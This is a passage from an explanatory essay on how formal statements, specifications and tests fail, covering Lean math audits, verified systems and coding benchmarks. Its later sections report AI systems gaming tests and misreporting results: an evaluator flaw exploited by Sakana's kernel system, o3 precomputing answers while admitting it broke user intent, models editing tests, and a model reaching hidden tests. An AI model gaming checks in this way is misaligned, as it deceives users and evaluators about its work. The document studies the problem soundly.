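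*Formal Conjectures* traces misformalisations to three levels. Some are translation errors, where the informal statement was clear and the formaliser got it wrong. In others, the informal statement was accurate but left out details that its readers would fill in, such as the height of the box. In the rest, the informal source doesn't say what its author intended, which may have happened with problem 124. Someone expert only in Lean can often fix a translation error, but fixing a faulty source may require a specialist in the subject.

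Problem statements also go wrong outside formal languages. The very hard problems in FrontierMath, a set from the research organisation Epoch AI, require a final answer that a program can check rather than a proof in Lean. Epoch AI's June 2026 update, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. That figure isn't directly comparable with the Lean audits, but experts wrote these problems too.

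### Translating mathematics by machine

Writing formal statements is slow and error-prone, so researchers have tried to automate it. In autoformalisation, a system, usually a language model, translates informal mathematics into a formal language. For example, it might turn a problem written in English into a Lean statement. Lean can check that the statement's symbols and types fit together, but the flat box would pass that test. No automatic check can reliably determine whether the translation is faithful to the original problem.

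One common method is back-translation, in which a language model turns the Lean statement back into English and another model judges whether the result is equivalent to the original problem. By this measure, a translator called Herald was about 97% accurate on miniF2F, but Ospanov and colleagues report that Lean experts who read its translations found 66% of them accurate. For another translator, Kimina, experts judged about 88 to 91% of translations faithful on the original miniF2F. That share fell to about 76% on versions of the same problems closer to the competition wording.

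These figures come from a setting where the translator could make up to 128 attempts at each problem. With one attempt, the automatic judge was stricter than the experts on Herald's translations of the original test problems, passing 49.6% of them against the experts' 55.3%. With 128 attempts, it passed 97.5% and the experts 62.7%. Ospanov and colleagues suspect that the judge hallucinates more often when it sees more attempts. Selection may also explain much of the gap. If a judge wrongly passes 3% of bad translations and only one of the 128 has to pass, the chance that at least one gets through when all are bad is 1 − 0.97¹²⁸, or about 98%. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the experts read only the first translation that Lean accepted as grammatical. Still, this is the effect the transit planners feared, with a language model as the judge.

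Bad translations then inflate the results of whole systems. Ospanov and colleagues combined Kimina's translator with a strong prover, Goedel-V2, and started from the English problems. The combined system proved 77.5% of the original test set when every proof accepted by the kernel counted, but 49.2% when the experts gave no credit for excessively simplified problems.

By 2026 researchers were building judges that look for specific faults. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a description of each type of error and asked it to find them in 92 problems. It caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. They recommend using such a model as a first screen, with people making the final decision. *Fyan* (2026) describes a more elaborate audit that extracts the content of the English and the Lean separately and compares them piece by piece. On 835 pairs of statements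 it raised 39 false alarms, and it cost about 0.15 yuan per pair, about twenty times as much as asking a model once. *Fyan* prioritizes catching errors over avoiding false alarms, because a missed error carries over into everything built on the statement, while a false alarm only triggers another round of repairs.

Autoformalisation also brings human models back into theorem proving. To decide that "box" implies a positive height, a translator has to predict what a mathematician meant. Translators learn to do this from human writing, and people check whether the translations match the intended meaning. The difficulty that Kumar and Garrabrant saw in automating specification therefore arises even in mathematics. A human can write the statement instead, but that is slow, and the audits show that humans also make many mistakes.

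### What machines could prove by late 2026

The provers have improved quickly. *Formal Conjectures* includes a test of 100 statements. Half are research results that mathematicians had already proved informally, and the rest are easier. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6% in a single attempt without tools and 68% when it could run Lean and respond to its error messages. A second test consists of 100 problems that were open when the maintainers froze the set. The first modest runs solved none of them. The maintainers have since moved 17 to the solved list, 13 of them with a formal proof, although three of the 17 had already been settled in the literature.

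AI systems still fail to solve most harder problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%. Epoch AI cautions in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* that writing a result in Lean is almost a separate project from discovering it, so a low score may understate what a system can discover.

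A good formal statement is especially useful when someone announces a major result. In May 2026 ChatGPT disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in geometry. Xena (2026), in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, recalls that the announcement came with testimony from mathematicians who had checked the argument. Readers who couldn't follow the argument had to trust them. Two other results, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra and a solution to the Hopf problem in geometry, had a stronger check. Formal Conjectures already contained Lean statements of both problems, and formal proofs of those statements confirmed the results. This is close to an independent audit, because whoever wrote the statements could not have adjusted them to suit the proofs.

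OpenAI used the collection in the same way when it announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. It claimed that the equations can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Its Lean statement was the one in Formal Conjectures, with changes only to such things as notation and imported files. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the result establishes two of the four alternatives in the official statement of the Clay Millennium Prize problem. The other two concern fluids with no outside force. A formal proof of a breakdown under a force satisfies the official wording, but it doesn't show whether an unforced fluid always flows smoothly.

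In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many of them came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Lean's kernel checks the formal proofs, so readers of those results can concentrate on the statement and its definitions. Somebody still has to check the other proofs line by line.

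### Who picks the theorems

A perfect prover would return a proof of any formal statement that has one. Mathematicians could then stop refereeing long arguments and test a conjecture as soon as they had written it down. On Lean Zulip (2026), Joseph Myers discussed a batch of AI solutions to Erdős problems, of which 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. He thought formalising them could help separate the two groups, but would do little to show whether the correct ones had proved anything interesting.

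People currently make that judgement. Bloom chose the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős from 652 open ones. Epoch AI quotes his condition that a human solution to any of them would be "worthy of a paper in a high-level journal" and interest many people in the field. No kernel could check this condition, because it is about mathematicians. A measure meant to be independent of humans, such as the number of other theorems that follow from a result, would still need somebody to say which consequences count, because every theorem implies endless trivial variations of itself.

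Timothy Chow, writing on Lean Zulip, thought that computers would need to formulate good conjectures before they could excel at research. He meant conjectures whose solutions are likely to produce tools for other problems, and he credited Erdős with an uncanny ability to find them. Whether a result is useful as a tool depends less on taste than whether it is interesting. A prover could in principle measure how much a new theorem shortens other proofs, but it would still need a list of proofs that somebody wanted to shorten.

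The choice of theorems also depends on what people have already formalised. Buzzard pointed out in November 2025 that Mathlib still lacked the definitions needed to state the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem. The conjecture equates two quantities attached to certain curves, and Mathlib defined the curves but neither quantity. Number theory and combinatorics make up over half of Formal Conjectures, partly because it includes many Erdős problems and partly because the necessary definitions exist.

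Most of what people want is not a theorem, so Kumar and Garrabrant's doubt about usefulness would remain. If someone had described the track, the trains and the timetable in Lean, a perfect prover could show that the timetable never puts two trains on the same stretch of track, but not that the city needed the line. The prover's most direct practical use would probably be on computer programs, which are already formal objects, but people would still have to state formally what each program should do.

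## Writing software to a formal specification

Formal verification means giving a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification. The proof is like a proof in Lean, except that the theorem is about a program. The specification usually has a precondition, which must be true of the input, and a postcondition, which must then be true of the output.

### Specifying a sort

Suppose someone wants a program to sort a list of whole numbers, and they write the postcondition "the output is in non-decreasing order". A program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. They might add that the output must be as long as the input, but then a list of zeros passes. If they also require every number in the output to come from the input, a program can turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1. Requiring every input number to appear in the output rules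 that out, but a program can still turn 2, 1, 1 into 1, 2, 2.

The standard fix is to also require the output to be a permutation of the input, which means that each number occurs as often in the output as in the input. The specification then allows exactly one correct output for every list of numbers.

The specification still doesn't limit running time or memory. A program could try every arrangement of the list until it found one in order. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, so at a billion per second the search could take 77 years.

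Suppose a personnel office sorts an alphabetical staff list by department. The postcondition compares only departments, so it accepts any order of colleagues within a department, though the office probably expected them to stay alphabetical. Another clause can require the sort to be stable, which means that records that compare equal keep their original order. The office also has to specify where Öberg goes, since Swedish puts Ö after Z and German dictionaries put it with O. The rule it chooses is a human convention, but a program can apply it without modelling the people who follow it.

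Each repair came from imagining a particular bad program. The author can keep adding clauses this way, but the formal text doesn't show how many are still missing.

### How verified systems have failed

Larger programs offer more room for such omissions. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three formally verified research prototypes that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They read the code, tested it with duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and failing system calls, and found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols, the rules that keep the servers consistent, although they spent more than eight months looking. Four unverified systems had 12 reported protocol bugs in one year. Those systems were larger and had far more users, so the bug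 counts aren't directly comparable, but the proofs do seem to have prevented bugs in the part they covered.

Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, show a similar pattern. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random C programs, ran each through several compilers and compared the results. A compiler that disagreed with the majority was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. One of the 11 was CompCert, which comes with a proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. All the other compilers had bugs in the middle stage, which rewrites code to make it faster, but they found none in CompCert's middle stage after about six years of processor time.

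The third case is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls memory and keeps applications apart). The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defects (departures from the specification) in about 10,000 lines of verified code since it finished the proof in 2009. This record comes from the project itself, and by definition it excludes errors in the specification.

The failures in these systems fall into three groups: wrong assumptions, wrong specifications and unverified parts.

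In the scheme "W and S imply R", a wrong assumption is a false statement in W. Chapar used algorithms that assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. In one test, a client wrote "NA" under a key and then replaced it with "Request". A second client read "Request" and wrote "Reply" elsewhere. A duplicate of the first message then arrived and restored "NA", so a third client saw the reply but not the request. CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor did not limit the size of a number in one kind of instruction. The compiler produced an instruction containing −44,432, although the field can't go below −32,768. The next tool in the chain caught the value, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would.

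According to the seL4 project's *What the Proofs Assume*, seL4's proofs assume that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, and that devices with direct access to memory are either absent or well behaved. The confidentiality proof also assumes that the model captures every channel through which information can leak. seL4's developers know this is false, because secrets can leak through timing, so the proof applies only to the channels in the model.

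The clearest case of a wrong specification is IronFleet's. Networks duplicate messages and clients resend them, so a server should recognise a repeated request and execute it only once. IronFleet's server did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. A bank running the altered server could have counted a deposit twice. The developers replied that their understanding of linearizability, the consistency property they had aimed to prove, did not include executing each request exactly once. They had known that the specification left this out, and they added a comment to the code saying so. In the other case, a check in one of Chapar's example clients repeated a condition that the program had just tested, so it could never fail.

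Only two of the 16 bugs were in specifications, but that count may understate how common specification bugs are. A fault in unverified code can crash a server during testing, while a clause missing from a specification has no visible effect as long as the program behaves correctly anyway, as IronFleet's did.

Most of the remaining failures were in unverified parts. Verdi erased its old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data. CompCert had six bugs in the stage that first reads the source code, which the proof didn't cover at the time. When the underlying prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool misread the verifier's output and passed any program, even one that asserted something false. The seL4 proofs leave out about 1,200 lines of start-up code and, on ARM processors, some 340 lines of assembly. The project has found small defects in every class of unverified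 code in the kernel.

These groups overlap. Fonseca and colleagues placed 11 of the 16 bugs in what they call the shim layer, the code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. They traced all 11 to a mismatch between that layer and the verified code's assumptions about it, so most could count either as false assumptions or as faulty unverified code. One of the 11 was in a function generated from verified code. The function ran out of memory and crashed its server when another Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof didn't cover memory use, which the sorting specification also omits.

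### People and tools that do not model humans

People wrote the specifications of these systems, as Kumar and Garrabrant demand. The main drawback is the effort. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, note that only a tiny fraction of software has a formal proof, because verification takes much more human labour than programming.

Tools that don't model humans can help people find gaps in a specification. Fonseca and colleagues built one that damages a program at random, for example by deleting statements, and checks whether the result still passes verification. If it does, the original program was doing something that the specification doesn't require. For three IronFleet functions, the tool needed an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to find a change that disabled the protection against repeated requests and still passed. The researchers also combined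 IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter, and proved that the result allowed a single operation to leave the counter at any value. This is obviously wrong for a counter, whereas the missing clause was hard to spot in the original text. Both methods showed what the specification permitted, but a person had to decide whether it mattered.

Other tools infer a specification from existing code by analysing a program, or its runs on many inputs, and reporting the properties that always hold. Applied to IronFleet's original server, such a tool might have reported that the server never executes the same request twice, which was the missing clause. But it would also report accidental properties. If a sorting program wrongly dropped repeated numbers, the tool would report that each number in the output is larger than the one before. That accurately describes the program, but a specification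 that included it would require the bug. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the tool's statements are indicative, and somebody has to choose which of them describe what the program should do.

Inferred properties are still useful for checking that a new version of a program behaves like the old one. They also carry some information about people, because competent programmers wrote most of the code for a purpose. This information amounts to an implicit but fairly limited model of humans, which includes what the programmers made the software do but little about how to persuade a reviewer.

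### Specifications written by language models

A language model can write the formal specification itself from an ordinary request. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 189 small programming tasks in Lean. Each task has a description in English, a correct program, a reference specification and a set of tests. People wrote or revised the material, and at least two of the researchers reviewed every task.

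To grade a specification, Ye and colleagues compare the programs it accepts with those that the reference accepts. Let Φ be the set of programs that meet the reference and Φ′ the set that meet the model's version:

sound: Φ′ ⊆ Φ  complete: Φ ⊆ Φ′

A sound specification accepts only correct programs, and a complete one accepts every correct program. "The output is in non-decreasing order" is complete but unsound, because it accepts every correct sort but also a program that always returns an empty list. A specification that requires a stable sort is sound but incomplete if the customer doesn't care about the order of equal records.

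Preconditions work the other way round, since a stricter one requires less of the program. One VERINA task is to remove the item at position k from a list, counting from zero. The correct precondition is that k is less than the length of the list. If a model writes "less than the length minus one", a program may do anything when asked to remove the last item, so the specification is unsound.

The grading software first tries to prove that each relation holds. If it can't, it tests the relation on examples, including a median of 12 per task that a correct specification must reject. A pass is therefore good evidence that the two specifications agree, though often not a proof.

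OpenAI's o3, the best model Ye and colleagues tested, wrote a sound and complete specification for 52.3% of the tasks in one attempt, and correct code for 72.6%. It proved that a given program met a given specification in only 4.9% of the tasks. Goedel-Prover-V2, a specialised prover, succeeded on 11.2% in one attempt. The best proof rate with 64 rounds of feedback from Lean was 20.1%.

In other benchmarks, the model receives the specification and must write the program and proof. Bursuc and colleagues call this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding" from a description in English. They collected 12,504 specifications in three languages and ran nine models on those that passed their quality checks, usually with five attempts per task. One of their sources was CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean problems with hand-written specifications.

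| Task | Language | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Vericoding, main set | Dafny | 82.2% |
| Vericoding, main set | Verus (for Rust programs) | 44.3% |
| Vericoding, main set | Lean | 26.8% |
| CLEVER problems only | Lean | 8.1% |

Dafny and Verus find much of each proof automatically, while in Lean the model has to construct it. Bursuc and colleagues also suspect that models' training in Lean has been mainly on mathematics.

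These figures all come from 2025 models, and the proof scores in particular are probably too low for late 2026, because provers have improved quickly on mathematics. On an older test, where the model only has to complete a proof for an existing Dafny program, the best result from a single model rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025, when all the models together reached about 96%. The tasks are also small. Most of Bursuc and colleagues' problems have solutions under 100 lines. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses their benchmark together with Dalek Bench, which is closer to ordinary software work because it tests whether a system can complete or repair Lean proofs inside an existing code repository.

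Better provers don't fix bad specifications. Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen solved tasks for each language and source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. So in roughly a quarter of this small sample, the model had proved its program correct against the wrong specification. In Dafny, when a specification was weak enough to allow a trivial program, the models wrote one. Bursuc and colleagues count these as valid solutions to a different task, which is technically right, but a customer would still not have the program they wanted.

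### The human model in the translation

A language model that turns "sort the staff list by department" into a postcondition has to guess whether the office wants names to stay alphabetical within each department. It can guess well because it has learned from a great deal of human writing what people usually mean by such requests. That knowledge is a human model, which Kumar and Garrabrant's demand rules out, and it enters at the same point as in autoformalisation of mathematics.

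A model of humans may matter much less once a request has been translated into a formal specification. Bursuc and colleagues gave language models VERINA's English descriptions along with the formal specifications, and the results didn't improve significantly. The share of tasks solved by at least one model went from 87.3% to 86.6% in Dafny and from 46.8% to 37.8% in Verus. These models had all learned from human text and could pick up hints from names such as "removeElement", so the result doesn't show that a system without human models would do as well. But it suggests a division of labour in which a language model proposes the specification, people check it, and a system trained only on code and proofs writes the program.

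Under that arrangement, the system that understands people produces only a short text, and the system that writes the large, complicated program never learns who will review it. This keeps much of the benefit Kumar and Garrabrant wanted, provided the specification is actually checked.

### Whether a separate check is enough

A specification that someone has checked separately protects well against a faulty program. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a verified component can fail on a verified property only if the program has a bug and the specification or verifier has another bug that hides it. This should be rare if the two bugs are independent.

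Errors in a program and its specification are less likely to be independent when one language model writes both. Suppose a shop asks for a program that sorts its orders and removes repeats. The shop means orders entered twice, but the model takes "repeats" to mean further orders from the same customer, and writes both the specification and the program that way. The proof that the program meets its specification succeeds, but the program removes orders the shop wanted to keep.

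VERINA gives weak evidence of how strongly such errors are correlated. If o3's successes on code and on specifications were independent, it would get both right on 38% of the tasks (0.726 × 0.523). It actually got both right on 41.2%. The difference is about six tasks and could be due to chance, or to some tasks being harder for both code and specifications. It also doesn't show whether the code and the specification were wrong in the same way, which would let a bad program pass verification.

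In Ye and colleagues' full test, a model writes the code, the specification and the proof from an English description. The proof must show that the code meets a reference specification the model didn't write, because otherwise the model could make its own code and specification match and get an easy proof. The best models passed only 3.2% of tasks. Bursuc and colleagues likewise stop models from editing the specification, because a model could replace the postcondition with "true", which every program satisfies.

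Outside a benchmark there is no reference specification, so people have to check the model's version directly. It is usually easier to read than the program. In VERINA, the median specification has 4 lines and the median program has 9, though the longest specification has 62 lines and the longest program has 38. Reviewers can also test the specification on wrong outputs it should reject, such as 1, 2, 2 for the input 2, 1, 1. Someone who hasn't seen the model's version should choose these examples, for the same reason that the transit planners might hold back some of their criteria.

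These checks catch wrong clauses better than missing ones, because a reviewer who doesn't think of running time won't notice that the specification omits it. A language model may well notice more omissions than a tired engineer, which is a good practical reason to use one. But if developers train it on reviewers' approval, the separate check becomes weaker evidence, as the transit planners' approval did.

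### Leaving humans out of the top-level specification

Some alignment researchers hope to write a specification for advanced AI that refers to human values, or to a procedure for discovering them. A researcher in formal verification has recently argued that this is bad engineering, because complex specifications are the largest source of risk in a verified system and human values resemble a complicated old program that nobody designed to be readable. The complexity also spreads into the implementation and the proof. A specification with ten separate concerns has 45 pairs of concerns, and if each pair can interact, the proof for N concerns may need on the order of N² cases.

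The proposed remedy is to verify a larger system. Someone who proves a program correct at the level of C has to trust a formal definition of C, which is long and easy to get wrong. If the proof also covers the compiler and the hardware, the definition of C becomes an internal step. An error in it either blocks the larger proof or makes no difference to the final result. Similarly, an AI system could build detailed models of people even if its top-level specification didn't mention them. A proof would show that those models served the top-level goal, so nobody would have to trust them separately. The researcher says this is worth attempting but concedes that people may not be clever enough to find such a specification.

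The engineering half of the argument fits the evidence. A proof that extended to the assembler would probably have exposed the missing limit in CompCert's description of the PowerPC. Combining IronFleet's specification with a counter exposed the missing clause about repeated requests.

The counter also shows the limit of the method. It revealed the problem because people expect one operation on a counter to have one definite effect. If the top-level specification had required only that the counter never go down, executing an increment twice would have satisfied it, and the proof would have succeeded. An inner error that does not affect the top-level goal may still matter greatly to people, unless the goal already includes what they care about. Fonseca and colleagues make the same point about combining proofs, which does not establish that the top-level specification is correct.

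For a compiler, the top level can be the behaviour of a machine, and users can judge for themselves whether that behaviour is useful. An AI system that acts widely in the world has no such boundary, and extending the proof outward brings in the people the system affects, much as repairing the level-crossing requirement brought in pedestrians and drivers. A short specification that leaves those people out is easier to check, but it may be incomplete, as "the output is in non-decreasing order" is for a sorting program.

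The proposal also differs from what Kumar and Garrabrant asked for. The specification doesn't mention humans, but the system may model them in as much detail as helps it achieve its goal. If the goal were wrong, that system would know a great deal about the people trying to correct it.

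## Programs scored by tests and timers

Few programs come with a formal proof, so programmers mostly rely on tests. A test runs a program on one input and compares the output with an expected answer. A computer can do this in seconds, so AI developers use tests for training as well as for checking. In reinforcement learning from automatically checked rewards, a language model writes several programs for the same task, and software scores each one by running the tests, without a person judging the results. The training algorithm then changes the model so that programs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. If the task is about speed, a timer supplies part of the reward.

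*Kevin* (2025) describes a model that learned in this way to write CUDA kernels, the small programs that do numerical work on Nvidia's graphics processors. Its 180 training tasks came from KernelBench, a collection in which each kernel must compute the same result as a piece of standard code, preferably faster. The model's share of correct kernels rose from 56% to 82%. But a model can earn reward by copying the standard code instead of writing a kernel, so the researchers had to enforce strict rules against such tricks.

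Correctness and speed don't depend on anyone's preferences, so writing programs to be scored on them looks like the sort of human-independent task that Kumar and Garrabrant asked for. But the specification is only what the scoring software checks, which is usually much less than the programmer wants.

### What a finite set of tests lets through

Suppose someone wants a program that decides whether a year is a leap year. A leap year must be divisible by 4, and if it ends in 00, it must also be divisible by 400. The tests are 2023 (no), 2024 (yes) and 2000 (yes). A program that only checks divisibility by 4 passes all three but gets 1900 wrong. A program that stores the three expected answers and returns "no" for every other year also passes all three.

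The calendar repeats every 400 years, so a correct program has to get 400 yes-or-no answers right. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible sets of answers. Each test fixes one answer and halves the number of possible sets, so the three tests leave 2³⁹⁷, only one of which is correct.

Choosing the tests after the program is finished helps catch stored answers, but is much less effective at catching rare mistakes. If the scorer draws 100 years at random, the table of answers will almost certainly fail, because about a quarter of all years are leap years. The divisible-by-4 program is wrong for only 3 years in 400, so it passes with probability 0.9925¹⁰⁰, or about 47%.

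*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison on 30 larger tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. Coding agents (language models that edit files and run programs over many steps) received a written specification and visible tests of each feature. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination. On the C compiler task, one agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same run had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

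Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden pass rates reward hacking, which seems too broad. They found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but failed together, as in a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. A hurried human programmer could make the same mistake, but the visible score is just as misleading as it is after a deliberate exploit. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

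### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write and improve kernels. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim of speed-ups "as high as 10—100x" over standard code. An outside reader examined the kernels and found that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The news article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reproduces a statement in which Sakana confirmed this and apologised. The company added that the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks.

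Sakana researchers Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) later measured the effect of such flaws in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a new version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 when they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some of the fake speed-ups were between 50 and 120 times. Just four fake 80-fold results among 200 tasks would raise a true average of 1.49 to 3.06.

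Some of the flaws were in the tasks. A few had inefficient standard code, which made an ordinary kernel look impressive. Others had outputs so small that rounding error could make a wrong answer hard to tell from a right one. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* also reports a flaw in the scorer, which could give full marks to a kernel that did nothing because of where the scorer read the output from.

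Programs that game their tests are likely to rank near the top when sorted by speed. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) therefore checked for gaming when it compared its own kernels with Sakana's archive of about 30,000. For each of 59 problems, the researchers took the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct and reviewed it. If it failed, they moved on to the next fastest.

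### Models that recognise the cheat

Unlike the robot arm that flipped its Lego block, recent language models often have some idea of what their designers want. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's model o3 by METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems. METR found reward hacking in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 runs on HCAST, a larger set of software tasks. The rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder. On one task, making a script run faster, o3 cheated in all 21 runs, typically by working out the answer beforehand and storing it.

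After o3 proposed one of its cheating plans, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" every time, although on some other tasks it reliably answered "yes". METR also paid people to get the best scores they could on its tasks and knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. The comparison is imperfect because people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

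METR had to decide which runs counted as cheating, and it thinks it may have missed many. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided most of this work by changing tests to contradict the written task, so that any pass shows that the model broke the specification. In the "one-off" version, a single expected answer is wrong, as if the leap-year tests required the answer that 2024 is not a leap year. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different answers to the same question. The researchers told models to follow the written task, and to stop and explain if a test was flawed.

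Many of the tasks came from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects. Zhong and colleagues kept the 349 tasks whose altered tests failed both with the original human fix and with no fix. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions of short competition problems. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that detected a particular test or returned different outputs for the same input on successive calls.

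These percentages don't measure how often models cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. In the one-off version, a model might also sincerely take the altered test as a correction to the task, despite the instructions it was given. GPT-5 still passed more than half of the conflicting version, where that explanation is less plausible.

Models released since then still exploit specifications. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested frontier models in eight settings, including some outside coding, and found that every model did so, xAI's Grok 4 most often.

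### A score that depends on what counts as cheating

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR estimates it from over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the attempts flagged as cheating.

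| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, even though they come from the same runs. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

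METR considers none of the three measurements robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. METR also notes that prompts and task wording can affect the cheating rate. The scoring software produced a result for every run, but people had to set the rules for what counted as a fair solution.

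### Tests that reject correct work

A scorer can also fail a program that does the task as described. Each SWE-bench problem pairs a bug report with tests that came with the developers' fix. Those tests may check details that aren't in the report.

Three experts reviewed each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified before its release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of the 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found that 59.4% had flaws in the tests or description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation. For instance, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%,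 the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The remaining flawed problems had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model found hard, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. But it is still 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, before counting any flaws in the other 362. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

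Some models passed flawed problems anyway, apparently from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the project's release notes. A narrow test can therefore reward a model for having seen the answer during training.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated pipeline with a final human check marked 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks (27.4%) as broken, while engineers marked 249 (34.1%). OpenAI put the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. By then frontier models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, or 587 tasks. A model with that score must have passed at least 56 of the tasks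 the pipeline marked as broken, and at least 105 of those the engineers marked. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. Others have unstated requirements that a model may guess or remember.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how many wrong fixes such tests accept. He asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to write fixes that would pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified problems without solving them, then compared their behaviour with that of the human-written fix. At least one passing fix behaved differently for 22.4% of the problems, and the figure was 57.8% with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. Different behaviour isn't always wrong, because a bug report may allow several reasonable fixes. Counting only differences on inputs that the report described, the figures were 8.2% and 21.8%.

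Mistakes of this kind also get into training. Rajan examined 873 solutions from a public dataset whose developers had used it to train a coding agent. All had passed their tests, and none had the same text as the reference fix. On a case the task described, 169 gave a different result from the reference fix, and a model reviewer judged 60 of these (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong. No person checked those verdicts, and two other model reviews gave rates between 6.4% and 10.5%.

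### What the remedies achieve

Hiding the tests works well against cheating. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, it cut the pass rate on impossible tasks to nearly zero, but models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Giving models read-only access to the tests restored performance on the ordinary tasks and stopped models from editing the tests, but not from writing code that recognised them. Hidden tests, which SWE-bench used from the start, are fair only if the written task covers everything they check. They also may not stay hidden, since METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol obtain information about hidden tests in some runs.

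Adding more visible tests is a less reliable remedy. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap between visible and hidden test scores fell from 35 points to 9 on their database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler task.

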